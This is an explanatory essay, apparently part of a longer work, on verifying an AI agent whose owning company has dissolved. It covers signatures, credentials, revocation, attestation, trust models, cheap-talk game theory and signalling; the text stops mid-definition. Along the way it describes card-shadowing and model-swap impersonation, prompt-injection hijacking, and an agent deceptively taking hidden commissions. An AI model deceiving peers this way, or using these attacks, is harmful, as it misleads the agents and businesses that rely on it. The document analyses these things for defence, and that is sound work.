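P has five claims to check before it acts on the notice, and each needs different evidence.

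| Claim | What it means for R | Evidence P could use |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has altered the card since its author signed it | A signature over the card |
| Possession | The sender holds the private key | A fresh signature over data that P has just chosen |
| Continuity | This is the agent P dealt with in February | The old key, the software, past behaviour |
| Authority | The company authorised R until 3 March, and nobody does now | A credential from the company, and proof that it has lapsed |
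| Intention | R will finish the orders it accepted by 5 March | No direct evidence |

A sender can pass some of these checks and fail others. A thief who copied R's private key would pass the checks for integrity and possession, even though P would be dealing with a different agent.

### Checking a signed card

The signer makes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Signing a card and checking it are both optional, according to AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for a framework for building agents. If P's developers never switched on checking, the company's signature on R's old card gave P no protection.

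The check that Ghumare describes works as follows:

1. P sets aside the card's signatures, because a signature cannot cover itself.
2. P rewrites the rest of the card in canonical form, which is one agreed way of writing the same data.
3. P reads the signature's header, which names the signing algorithm, the key's identifier and a web address that lists the signer's public keys.
4. P fetches the list and picks the key with that identifier.
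5. P joins the header to the canonical card and runs the algorithm on the result, using the signature and the public key. The signature is either valid or invalid.

Step 2 is needed because programs write the same data differently. `{"version": "1.2.0", "name": "Carrier Router"}` and `{"name":"Carrier Router","version":"1.2.0"}` have the same content, but a signature made over one would fail on the other. The canonical form sorts the fields and removes the spaces, which turns both into the second version. According to *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a software library for A2A, differences in ordering between two common programming languages would otherwise break verification. Both sides must also agree on which optional fields to include. If P's software adds blank fields that R left out, it will reject a genuine card, so a failed check doesn't prove forgery.

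A successful check proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this card, but it doesn't tell P who that was. An attacker can sign a false card with their own key, give the address of their own key list, and pass all five steps. Ghumare therefore says that signing protects a card's integrity but doesn't establish the signer's identity, and that P must decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. His guide describes an attack called shadowing, where someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address for requests. If the attacker keeps the original signature, step 5 fails. If the attacker signs the copy again with their own key, P is safe only if it insists on a key it already trusts.

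P trusts the company's key and must still be able to find it after the dissolution. If the key list is on the company's domain, it will disappear along with the card when the registration expires. A new owner of the domain could then publish a different key at the same address, and a card that R had nothing to do with would pass P's check. P can protect itself by storing the company's public key now, not just the address where it found the key.

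### Checking the sender

Anyone can download R's signed card and serve a copy from another computer. To show that it holds R's private key, the sender has to sign something new, such as a random number that P has just generated.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, describes how this works for access tokens, the digital passes that agents attach to their requests. Anyone who steals an ordinary "bearer" token can use it. With a proof-of-possession token, the agent must also sign each request with its key, including the request's time, its address and a number used only once. A thief who doesn't have the key can't use the token.

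Continuity is harder to check because "the same agent" can mean several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent (its instructions, tools and credentials) and the particular process that is running. If R restarts on another computer with its memory and settings intact, P has no reason to care that the process is new. P may care a great deal if someone puts a different model behind R's address, but it can't detect that change from the key, which stays the same.

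Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that existing identity schemes miss this kind of swap. An attacker can register a valid identity, build up a good reputation and then change the model. They propose combining the key with a fingerprint of the model and a record of how the agent behaves over time, so that a swap shows up as a mismatch. P could do a rough version of this by comparing R's carrier choices in March with those in February. However, R's choices may change for an innocent reason, such as a carrier no longer accepting bookings on the company's account, and an impostor could copy R's habits for a while.

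R can help by using its old key to sign a statement that names its new one. Even if no organisation has ever backed R's key, P can use the key to recognise R. *Signature-Keys* (2026), an Internet-Draft, includes a scheme in which the sender puts its public key in the message, so that the receiver can verify a sender who uses a pseudonym. P would learn that the same key signed today's message and last month's, which may be the most R can offer.

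### Credentials and delegation

P usually relies on a credential as evidence of R's authority. This is a statement signed by a third party, in this case the company. The company writes down what R may do, adds R's public key and an expiry date, and signs the result. P checks the company's signature, asks R to prove that it holds the matching private key, and checks that the company hasn't withdrawn the credential. P then knows what the company said about R when it signed.

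The credential is only as reliable as its issuer, since a careless or compromised issuer can sign false statements. P may also infer too much from a true statement. For instance, a credential for booking carriers is not evidence that R can handle customs forms.

An agent often passes part of its authority to another agent. Suppose the company allowed R to spend $2,000 a day on carriers, and R gave a second agent $500 of this to book refrigerated lorries. A carrier that receives a booking from the second agent needs to trace the permission back to the company through a chain of signed grants, and check that no agent in the chain has more authority than the one before it.

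Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth 2.0, the most common system for granting software access to accounts, handles one such step well. Some newer tokens name both the person who gave permission and the agent using it. Longer chains have no widely used format, and services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. If one grant covers "freight booking" and the next "transport services", a program can't determine whether the second is narrower. According to the review, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised a particular action three or four steps down the chain.

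### Revocation

An issuer can withdraw a credential before it expires. It may publish a list of withdrawn credentials, which P must remember to check, or send out a notice. Otsuka and colleagues describe a protocol for such notices, the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, in which an identity provider immediately tells every subscribed service that a credential is no longer valid.

Both methods depend on someone deciding to revoke the credential. Suppose R's credential from the company is valid until 31 December. On 4 March the company no longer exists, but its signature is still valid, R still holds the key, and nobody has listed the credential as withdrawn. P's check succeeds even though R's relationship with the company has ended.

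Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, has listed risks of agents that include "orphaned" identities, which remain after someone shuts an agent down, and dormant credentials that an attacker could exploit. In R's case, the agent is still running but the organisation has shut down.

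An expiry date works even if nobody is watching. If the company had issued credentials for one day at a time, R's would have lapsed by the evening of 4 March. But expiry doesn't help P if a program always renews the credentials automatically, because the company's renewal server may be running on prepaid credit, just as R is. A person must occasionally have to take part in the renewal.

R is also trying to prove a negative, which is difficult. A credential can show that a company authorised R, but not that R has no principal. P's retailer can confirm the company's dissolution in a public register. That would support R's account, but it wouldn't rule out that someone else had taken control of R since.

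### Hardware attestation

Attestation gives P evidence about R's software. R's program runs in a sealed region of a processor, like the one tee_hee_he used. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a built-in key. P checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If they match, P knows that this exact program is running on a genuine processor, and that even the computer's owner can't alter it.

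P needs to know which fingerprint to expect, and would normally learn this from the company. After the dissolution, any update to R's software will change the fingerprint, and nobody will be there to vouch for the new one. If R calls a language model on another firm's servers, attestation of R's own server doesn't cover the model. Otsuka and colleagues add that someone can run the same program in sealed regions on many machines, so P can't be sure that it is dealing with the only R.

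### The six trust models

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) sorts the ways agents can come to trust each other into six models. The table matches these models with the five claims.

| Model | Basis for trust | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Signed credentials, usually from a third party | Authority, and continuity if the credential names the agent's key |
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | None on its own |
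| Proof | Signatures, attestation and other cryptographic evidence | Integrity, possession and continuity of the software |
| Stake | Collateral that the agent loses if it misbehaves | Intention, indirectly |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier dealings | Continuity and intention, both indirectly |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | None, but it limits the damage if a claim is false |

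An Agent Card belongs to the claim model. Hu and Rong find that A2A relies mainly on claims and constraints, and uses some credentials for the connection between agents. This approach suits companies that already know each other but is weak among strangers.

One paper concludes that no single trust model is enough, and recommends asking for more evidence as the possible harm increases. Its scheme has four tiers. In T0, the lowest, agents only read public information, so self-descriptions and any available credentials are enough. T1 covers small or reversible actions and requires signed requests, lasting records and a small deposit. In T2, where mistakes have serious consequences, each transaction needs strong proof, such as attestation, and collateral that reflects the worst possible loss. T3 covers critical and life-critical work, and adds human approval and an institution accountable for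 the outcome.

P's orders probably belong in T1, since the retailer can usually rebook a missed collection, though at a cost. R could sign its replies and keep records, but its prepaid computing credit may not work as a deposit. R would struggle to reach a higher tier, because Hu and Rong want agents in the upper tiers to be tied to a legal entity or to a vetted pseudonym with someone behind it who can be held responsible. They also advise resetting trust whenever an agent's ownership changes, so P should put R on probation after the dissolution, however good R's record is.

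Hu and Rong based this recommendation on a comparison of designs on paper and did not test whether the tiers reduce losses. They also give no amounts for the boundaries between tiers. They assume that a platform will step in when an agent attempts something above its tier, but R and P deal directly with each other, so P would have to enforce the tiers itself. Even the strongest evidence has a limit. Hu and Rong write that "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment," which means an agent can prove that it followed a harmful policy exactly.

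### Standards in late 2026

Otsuka and colleagues judged the existing standards in April 2026 and found that none covers the whole life of an agent's identity. The most mature ones identify running processes inside companies' computer systems. They rated OAuth 2.0 and A2A as partial solutions. A more ambitious draft for agent authentication still had a section on security that read "TODO Security". The review lists five gaps:

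- Nobody can verify what an agent intends.
- Responsibility gets lost when agents delegate to other agents.
- Valid credentials don't show that an agent is unique or that nobody has hijacked it.
- Organisations can't see much of what their agents do. In one survey that the review cites, they monitored or secured an average of 47.1% of them.
- Checking every action of a large number of agents may cost too much.

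The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took up some of these problems at IETF 127, its November 2026 meeting. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the groups responsible for OAuth and for identifying running software held a joint session on whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it, which OAuth has not always made clear. A separate session covered delegation and how to trace what agents do. Flanagan expects that deciding when to use the new mechanisms and what information to send through them will be at least as hard as developing them.

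The US National Institute of Standards and Technology received about 650 responses to a paper on agent identity that it published in February. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that respondents disagreed over whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, with more in favour of adapting. In November a World Bank specialist assessed what government services can check before they let an agent act. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, she rated the infrastructure strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing whom an agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. The means of confirming that an agent has permission for a specific action were still "to be built".

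All this work is about proving who is behind an agent. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), another Internet-Draft, defines an agent as software that carries out tasks on behalf of a principal. R has had no principal since 3 March, so it no longer fits that definition. None of these efforts appears to offer R a standard way to show that it has no principal.

### Should every agent be tied to a person?

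Some researchers would not allow an agent like R to operate at all. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Binding Agent ID* that every agent should be bound to a person or organisation that is liable for it. They consider this the only workable arrangement at present, because the law attributes an agent's acts to its principal. They also consider an ordinary key insufficient, because it doesn't show who operates the agent or which program is running.

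In Lin and colleagues' system, the owner first registers a biometric, such as a fingerprint, with the agent. The owner then proves that they are a real person without publishing their name, and a blockchain record links owner and agent. When the agent meets a stranger, it sends a credential listing its permissions and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it is running the registered program without disclosing the data behind that claim. In their prototype, checking the proof took milliseconds.

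Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports a similar commercial example from a webinar by Indicio, a company that sells digital credentials. A traveller named Sarah gives her household's AI assistant the login to her frequent-flyer account, and one night it spends 120,000 of her miles. The airline can't tell whether her husband had asked the assistant about a flight or someone had hijacked the account. Indicio proposes tying each agent to a credential that a government or bank has issued to the agent's user.

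Such a rule would have helped P, because if the company had bound R to one of its directors, P's retailer would still have had someone to contact after the company dissolved. Directors might well refuse, though, since one purpose of a company is to protect them from personal liability. The record could also go out of date, as R's card did.

Flanagan accepts that liability may be the best reason to identify agents, but she worries about privacy, because services could use the identifiers to link everything a person's agents do. She gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That request would disclose far more than a list of the airline websites they visited. She points out that a service can often establish that an agent has permission without learning who gave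 it.

Technical measures only partly meet this objection. If an agent shows the same key everywhere, websites can track its user, and if services check agents against a central list, whoever runs the list sees every booking. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide a credential's contents, but Otsuka and colleagues note that each check still leaves a record of when it took place and who asked for it, and that many records together reveal behaviour in detail. They also warn that strict rules can drive legitimate agents without the right credentials into unmonitored channels.

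The privacy objection is strong for personal assistants but much weaker for R, which worked for a company whose name was already on its card. It would be reasonable to require that someone be liable for any agent that handles large sums or could do serious harm, and to let other agents prove only what each transaction needs. R could then keep suggesting carriers but could not hold the retailer's money.

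### What the checks leave out

If every check succeeds, P knows that nobody has altered R's announcement, that the sender holds R's key, that the software is the same as in February, and that the company has dissolved. P still doesn't know whether R will finish the orders it accepted, or whether it is trying to find the cheapest reliable carrier. R might favour a slightly more expensive carrier that pays it a commission, and its replies would still be properly signed and come from the expected program.

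If an attacker takes over an agent by hiding instructions in its input, a sealed processor will run the agent exactly as before, and its credentials will stay valid. Otsuka and colleagues call this problem the semantic intent gap. They consider enforcing rules while the agent is running, which can block forbidden actions, but an agent that follows every rule while pursuing a different goal would still pass. They also discuss linking a model's internal states to its identity, but this shows only that the states belong to that model, not that its reasoning is sound. They leave open whether anyone could ever prove intent cryptographically.

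No identity check can show a peer what the announcing agent intends. A signed promise is still useful, because the agent can't later deny making it and the peer can compare it with what the agent delivers. Whether the peer should believe the promise beforehand depends on what the agent would gain by breaking it, which a signature doesn't show.

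## When a stated intention can be believed

In its announcement, R promises to finish the orders that it accepted by 5 March. The promise is cheap talk, because R loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and P can't check it when it arrives. How far P should rely on it depends on which other agents would have made the same promise in R's place.

### How a promise changes an estimate

Suppose P thinks that 70% of agents like R are cooperative, which here means that they would finish the orders, and that every cooperative agent would promise to do so. Let u be the share of uncooperative agents that would make the same promise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

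probability that R is cooperative, given the promise = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3u)

If every uncooperative agent would promise too, u is 1 and P's estimate stays at 70%. If only 30% of them would, the estimate rises to 0.7 / 0.79, or about 89%. If none would, it rises to 100%.

P can't choose a convenient value for u. Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) explains that in equilibrium, the listener's beliefs must match what senders actually do. An equilibrium is a situation where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. An uncooperative agent that would gain from P's trust will make a promise if it loses nothing by doing so, so P needs a reason to think that some uncooperative agents wouldn't. Economists call an equilibrium "pooling" if all types of sender send the same message, and "separating" if each type sends a different one.

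### When both sides want the same thing

An agent has no reason to lie if it wants the same outcome as the listener. Suppose R's computing credit may run out before Friday, and only R can see the balance. P can send Friday's orders to R or to another router. Both agents want the orders to go to R if it will still be running, and elsewhere if it won't. R can therefore tell P whether it will be running, and P can believe it.

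Philosophers call this a Lewis signalling game, after David Lewis. The words don't matter, as long as both sides use them the same way. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who is applying to a company with a demanding job and an undemanding one. She wants the job that suits her ability, since she would be bored if it were too easy and stressed if it were too hard, and the company wants the same match. She could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, and still get the right job if the company knew the code.

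The company could also ignore what Sally says. It initially considers high and low ability equally likely, so in the example it would always offer her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one. Sally would then have no reason to say anything informative, so the company would be right to ignore her. Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium like this. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when the two sides share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They argue that people start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

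P can ask the same question about R. In a second version of the example, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will always claim high ability, so the claim is uninformative. Sobel's general rule is that cheap talk can be informative only if different types of sender want different responses. If cooperative and uncooperative agents both want P's orders, P learns nothing from "I will cooperate" and keeps its estimate at 70%.

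### When interests partly diverge

R's interests may be close to P's but not identical. Suppose R starts charging P a small fee per order, and P asks what share of tomorrow's orders R can handle properly. R knows the answer, t. P knows only that t is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. P wants to send R a share of t. R wants the fees from extra orders, but not many more orders than it can handle, so it would prefer t + b. The number b measures how far their interests diverge. Each agent's loss is the square of the gap between the share P sends and the share that agent wanted.

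This is the standard example of the model introduced in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). R can't credibly give an exact figure. If P believed it, R would add b to the truth. If P subtracted b to correct for this, R would add 2b, and so on. But R can credibly send one of a few broad messages, because the smallest exaggeration available may then be larger than R wants.

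Suppose b is 0.05, so R wants five percentage points more than it can handle. Three messages are possible:

| R's message | What R can handle | What P sends |
|---|---|---|
| "A few" | Less than 13% | 7% |
| "Some" | 13% to 47% | 30% |
| "Most" | More than 47% | 73% |

P sends the midpoint of the range R reports. If R can handle 10%, it would like to receive 15%. The honest message, "a few", gets it 7%, which is 8 points too low. "Some" would get it 30%, which is 15 points too high. R tells the truth because that gets it closer to the amount it wants.

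The ranges follow from R's incentives:

1. At the boundary between two ranges, R must be indifferent between the two messages. Its preferred share, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between P's two responses.
2. For this to hold, each range must be 4b wider than the one below it.
3. The widths of all N ranges add up to 1, so the lowest has a width of 1/N − 2b(N − 1).
4. This width must be greater than zero, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

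With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so R can choose among at most three. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) gives a formula that, in this notation, puts boundary i at i/N + 2bi(i − N). With three messages, the two boundaries are therefore at about 0.133 and 0.467. With b = 0.25, the left side is exactly 1 for two messages, so R has only one message, which conveys nothing, and P does best to send half its orders whatever R says.

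*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) calculates how small b must be to allow a given number of messages. Two messages require b to be below 1/4, three below 1/12 (about 0.083), and four below 1/24 (about 0.042). R could report t exactly only if b were zero. Rough messages are still useful. With three messages, P's typical error is about 13 percentage points, compared with 29 if it ignored R.

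Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that the model has such equilibria, but the theorem was correct and they supplied a new proof. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses the model's formula as a benchmark for language models that give advice, since an adviser that reliably distinguishes more cases than the formula allows is revealing more than a self-interested adviser would.

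### What independence changes

Losing its principal reduces what R can credibly say only if the loss increases b. If the logistics company wanted R to win as many orders as possible, and R now has no use for the income, b could fall to zero and R could be more precise than before. If R has to earn money to keep running, b may rise, and an increase from 0.05 to 0.1 would reduce R's three messages to two.

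In the model, both sides also know b. P could estimate the company's b from its prices and contract, but it has much less information about R. An announcement should therefore explain how R pays for its computing and what R earns from each order, with evidence if possible. Otherwise P may treat R's messages as worthless even though R's interests are close to its own.

The size of the audience can matter too. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) extends the model to messages that other parties overhear. In one example, a sender with a bias of b in private has an effective bias of b + b² in front of a witness. A bias of 0.08 would rise to 0.0864, just enough to reduce the number of distinct messages the sender can credibly send from three to two. R might therefore be able to tell P more in a private reply than on its public Agent Card.

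R may also be able to convey more by making comparisons. Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a sender who knows several things can, under some conditions, credibly rank them even if it couldn't credibly state the value of any one. P might doubt R's claim to be good at both domestic and overseas shipping but believe its claim to be better at domestic, because exaggerating about one service would mean underselling the other. P could also ask a second agent that knows R's work. If neither agent's bias is too large, P may be able to respond to conflicting reports in a way that makes honesty the best choice for both.

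### Promises about what an agent will do

How many orders R can handle is a fact when R reports it. A plan is different because R may not have settled on it, and the way P responds to the announcement can change what R wants to do. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such messages:

- A message is self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out once the listener believed it.
- A message is self-signalling if the sender wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

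Suppose a lorry can collect P's goods from the north or the south dock, and both agents care only about using the same dock. If R says "north" and P believes it, R will want to send the lorry to the north dock. R would also have no reason to say "north" if it planned to use the south dock. The message passes both tests, so P should believe it.

Robert Aumann described a harder case in 1990, a version of the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or rabbits separately. Suppose R and P can either share a large lorry, which is cheap only if both commit to it, or book vans separately. Vans are scarce, so an agent that books them does slightly better if the other agent isn't booking them too. R's payoff comes first in each cell.

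| | P commits to the lorry | P books vans |
|---|---|---|
| **R commits to the lorry** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **R books vans** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Sharing the lorry is best for both agents, and neither would want to back out if it expected the other to commit. But an agent that commits alone gets nothing. If p is the probability that the other agent commits, the expected value of choosing the lorry is 9p, and that of choosing vans is 8p + 7(1 − p). An agent should choose the lorry only if p is at least 7/8.

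R's message "I will commit to the lorry" is self-committing, because R would want to commit if P believed it. Aumann objected that it isn't self-signalling. P's commitment raises R's payoff from 0 to 9 if R plans to commit, and from 7 to 8 if R secretly plans to book vans. R would therefore send the message in either case, and Aumann concluded that P learns nothing from it about R's plans.

Farrell and Rabin thought this argument was strong but suspected that talking would help anyway. Farrell had suggested earlier that the order might matter. If R has already chosen vans, it has a clear motive to mislead P. But if R speaks before it chooses, it may expect P to believe the message, in which case committing is R's best choice too.

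No such argument makes a promise believable in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. A promise to work hard fails both tests, because the partner who makes it wants the other to believe it whether or not it is sincere, and has no reason to keep it.

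If P pays R in advance for a single batch of orders and will never deal with R again, R's promise is of this last type. The promise is closer to the stag hunt if R needs P's cooperation to benefit from the work, for example because P's warehouse schedule makes R's bookings cheap.

### Experiments on Aumann's objection

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested the objection on 160 people at the University of Manchester. Each person played ten rounds against different opponents, and in half the sessions both players announced a plan before choosing. In one game, the safe choice earned 800 points whatever the other player did, so a player who intended to make it had nothing to gain by lying. The other game had payoffs like Aumann's.

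Players made similar announcements in both games, but they kept their agreements far more often in the game without a motive to lie. When both players had announced the better option, both chose it 93% of the time in that game and 25% of the time in the Aumann-type game.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, got a very different result with 252 people in Barcelona. Only one player in each pair sent a message, in writing. In Aumann-type games, 86% of pairs reached the better outcome when the sender wrote the message before choosing. In other sessions, senders chose before writing the message, and receivers knew this.

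| Experiment | Game and messages | Better outcome without messages | Better outcome with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | No motive to lie, both players announce | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Aumann-type, both players announce | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | Aumann-type, one message before the choice | 16% | 86% |
| Charness | Aumann-type, one message after the choice | 16% | 38% |
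| Charness | Prisoner's dilemma, one message before the choice | Not tested | 2% |

When Charness ran the Aumann-type game of Clark and colleagues with one-way written messages, 84% of pairs reached the better outcome, so the payoffs don't explain the difference between the two experiments. He suggests that two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret, that people may trust handwriting more than a message on a screen, or that students in the two experiments may have expected different things of their partners. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

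Messages helped in every version of Aumann's game, so his objection is too strong as a prediction about people. Farrell's point about timing has some support, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Of the six groups in which senders chose first, two almost always reached the better outcome and two soon almost never did. Charness's strictest statistical test couldn't distinguish these six groups from those that had no messages.

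The prisoner's dilemma result is much clearer. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 cases and kept the promise in only seven of those. Putting a promise in writing did little to make it credible when the sender had a good reason to break it.

R's announcement is a one-way message, the format that worked best. P should ask about R's plans before R has to make any bookings, since a promise is more credible while R still has a choice. But these experiments used students playing for small sums, and language models may keep their promises more or less often than people do.

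### Signals that cost something

A signal can be credible even when all types of sender want the same response, if some types lose more than others by sending it. Suppose P's trust is worth 10 to any agent in R's position, and R offers to send P a complete log of its bookings every day. A cooperative agent would lose 6 by doing this, in computing and privacy. An uncooperative agent that secretly takes commissions from carriers would lose the same 6 plus 8 in commissions, for a total of 14, which is more than P's trust is worth to it.

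If P trusts only agents that make the offer, a cooperative agent gains 10 − 6 = 4 by making it. An uncooperative agent would lose 4, so it stays silent. P's estimate then rises from 70% to 100% when it receives the offer. This separation requires that

cost to a cooperative agent < value of being trusted < cost to an uncooperative agent

A high cost is not enough to make a stated intention believable. If the commissions were worth only 2, the log would cost an uncooperative agent 8. Both types would offer it, so P would be back at 70% and neither type would gain from the log. If the log cost both types 12, neither would offer it.

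The idea comes from Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, in which workers use their schooling to show employers how able they are. The textbook chapter *Signalling* gives an example in which employers pay 2 to workers they think have low ability and 5.5 to those they think have high ability. Education costs a low-ability worker 4 and a high-ability worker about 1.5 (8 divided by the worker's ability). It raises pay by 3.5, so only high-ability workers choose to get educated. Education works as a signal even if they learn nothing useful.

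Agents can differ in how much they benefit from a signal instead of in how much it costs them. Sobel notes that even burning money can be informative. Suppose R spends 12 on something of no use to either R or P. If P's trust is worth 20 to R when R plans to serve P for a year, and 10 when R plans to leave next week, R will spend the money only if it plans to stay.

Separation is wasteful, however. In the logbook example, a cooperative agent ends up with 4 instead of the 10 it would have if P could see its intentions directly. Sobel points out that this waste doesn't shrink as dishonest senders become rarer. If only one agent in a thousand were uncooperative, the other 999 would still each have to give up 6 to set themselves apart, and it would be more sensible for P to trust everyone and accept an occasional loss. A costly signal also doesn't help a cooperative agent that lacks the resources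 to send it, which could easily be R's position. Deposits have the same problem.

Some signals cannot be faked. If R can prove how much computing credit it has left, P can learn something even from agents that show it nothing. Suppose agents like R have between one and six months of credit, and P prefers those with more. An agent with six months will show its balance. P will then assume that an agent that shows nothing has five months at most, so an agent with five months will show its balance too. The same reasoning applies down to two months, so P can conclude that an agent that shows nothing has only one month left.

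Sobel's example of a pianist shows a limit to this. The pianist can prove that she plays at least at a certain level, but not that she can't play better. Likewise, R can prove that it has at least a certain balance, but not that it has no second account.

### The secret handshake

R may also want to find other agents that have lost their principals, perhaps to share computing or pass on work. They could all put the same unusual label on their Agent Cards and cooperate only with agents that display it. The closest model of this is the "secret handshake", which Robson introduced in 1990 in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*.

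In the model, members of a large population meet in pairs, and strategies that earn more become more common. Among software agents, this could happen if developers copied whichever agents did well. The philosopher Brian Skyrms defines an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that can't be invaded, meaning that if everyone used it, a few mutants with a different strategy would always do worse than the rest.

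In a population that always books vans in the lorry game, every agent earns 7 per meeting. A few mutants then appear that display a label. When they meet an ordinary agent, they book vans and still earn 7. When they meet each other, they recognise the label and share a lorry, which earns them 9 without the risk of committing to the lorry alone. If 1% of the population are mutants, they average 7.02 and the others 7, so the mutants spread.

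The handshake can also invade a population of defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, as Wiseman and Yilankaya showed in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, but it doesn't last there. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) describes the full cycle. The table illustrates it with Farrell and Rabin's payoffs, less 0.01 for displaying the label.

| Population | What its members earn | Who invades | Why the invaders do better |
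|---|---|---|---|
| Plain defectors | 6 | Handshakers, which cooperate with each other | They earn 6.99 when they meet each other and 5.99 otherwise |
| Handshakers | 6.99 | Imitators, which display the label and defect | They earn 7.99 from each handshaker |
| Imitators | 5.99 | Plain defectors | They earn 6, because they save the cost of the label |

Because the label slightly lowers their payoff, the handshakers must make up more than 1% of the population before they do better than the defectors. Once they have taken over, a single imitator can start their decline. Handshakers earn only 4.99 whenever they meet an imitator, and as imitators spread, the label no longer predicts who will cooperate.

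A label such as "principal: none" would be very easy to copy. Even a physical resemblance can be faked. Sigmund (2009) describes an experiment in which researchers digitally blended photographs of players' partners with photographs of the players themselves. The players trusted partners who looked like them more.

### When a handshake lasts

Imitation doesn't benefit the imitator in every game. In the lorry game, an imitator that displays the label and books vans earns 8 from a handshaker, less than the 9 it would earn by sharing the lorry. The handshake therefore remains stable once everyone uses it. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) finds the same contrast between games in a model where signals and responses evolve together. Cooperation became almost universal in the stag hunt, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it persisted but remained less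 common than defection.

A handshake can also last in the prisoner's dilemma if it is hard to fake. An imitator in the table gains 1 by defecting on a handshaker, so copying stops being worthwhile if displaying the label lowers a defector's payoff by at least 1 more than it lowers a cooperator's, which is Spence's condition again. A label might meet this condition if an agent could display it only by publishing its booking log, but a line of text on a card would not.

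Repeated dealings help too, because agents can stop cooperating with an imitator after its first defection. Robson argued that with repetition, the handshake seems to make the evolution of cooperation inevitable in the end. That claim is about the very long run, so it gives an agent little assurance about the imitators it may meet soon.

Even without repetition, cooperation may keep returning. In the journal version of their paper (2001), Wiseman and Yilankaya found that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time as mutations become extremely rare, because handshakers invade again after each collapse. In some cases, raising the reward for defecting against a cooperator increased cooperation. But a population average doesn't help P much, because P needs to know whether the agent it is dealing with is an imitator.

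*Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) explains that the handshake works when established agents either can't see the newcomers' signal or gain nothing from seeing it. In the paper's model, where some agents can deceive others about their preferences and intentions, a stable population must still reach an efficient outcome, but efficiency no longer guarantees stability because deceivers may be able to exploit it.

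Past behaviour can make a handshake unnecessary. *Observations on Cooperation* describes an equilibrium in which agents base their decisions on what they have seen of a partner's earlier actions. Agents that use a handshake can't invade it, because nearly everyone already cooperates and the small gain from recognising each other is less than what they lose by signalling. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reports an experiment with human players. In games where messages shouldn't be credible, letting players see what their partners had done in the previous round was more effective than letting the partners talk. If R's promise is that kind of message, P should give more weight to the orders R has completed since 3 March than to anything on R's card.

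## What a request commits the other agent to

On 6 March, P asks R to book a refrigerated lorry to collect order 118 from the warehouse on 10 March. R has promised to finish only the orders it accepted by 5 March, so that promise doesn't cover this one. R now knows what P wants, but it is obliged to act only if it accepts the request or promised earlier to take orders of this kind.

### Requests as actions

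Most theories of agent communication start from the philosopher John Austin's idea that speaking is a way of acting. In the textbook chapter *Agent Communication*, Chopra and Singh (2011) give the example of a judge who marries a couple by declaring them married. Austin argued that speakers could rephrase anything they say to show the action involved. For example, "Send me the goods" becomes "I request that you send me the goods", and "I'll pay you $5" becomes "I promise that I'll pay you $5".

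A promise commits the speaker, but a request is about what the listener will do, so P controls whether it makes a request but not whether R carries it out. The judge's words marry the couple because a convention gives judges that power, and no convention gives P a similar power over R.

Cohen and Levesque, whose theory of teamwork explained when R must notify P, analysed a request as an attempt. In their account, someone who makes an attempt hopes for one result and intends to achieve at least a smaller one. P hopes that R will book the lorry, and intends at least that both agents know P wants this. If R reads the message and refuses, P has still made a request and achieved the smaller result.

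### How FIPA defines a request

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, turned these ideas into a language for software agents. In its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, FIPA (2002) defines 22 types of message, including "request", "agree" and "refuse". Each definition has preconditions, which must hold when the agent sends the message, and a "rational effect", which is the result the sender wants. If P asks R to do an action *a*, the definition is

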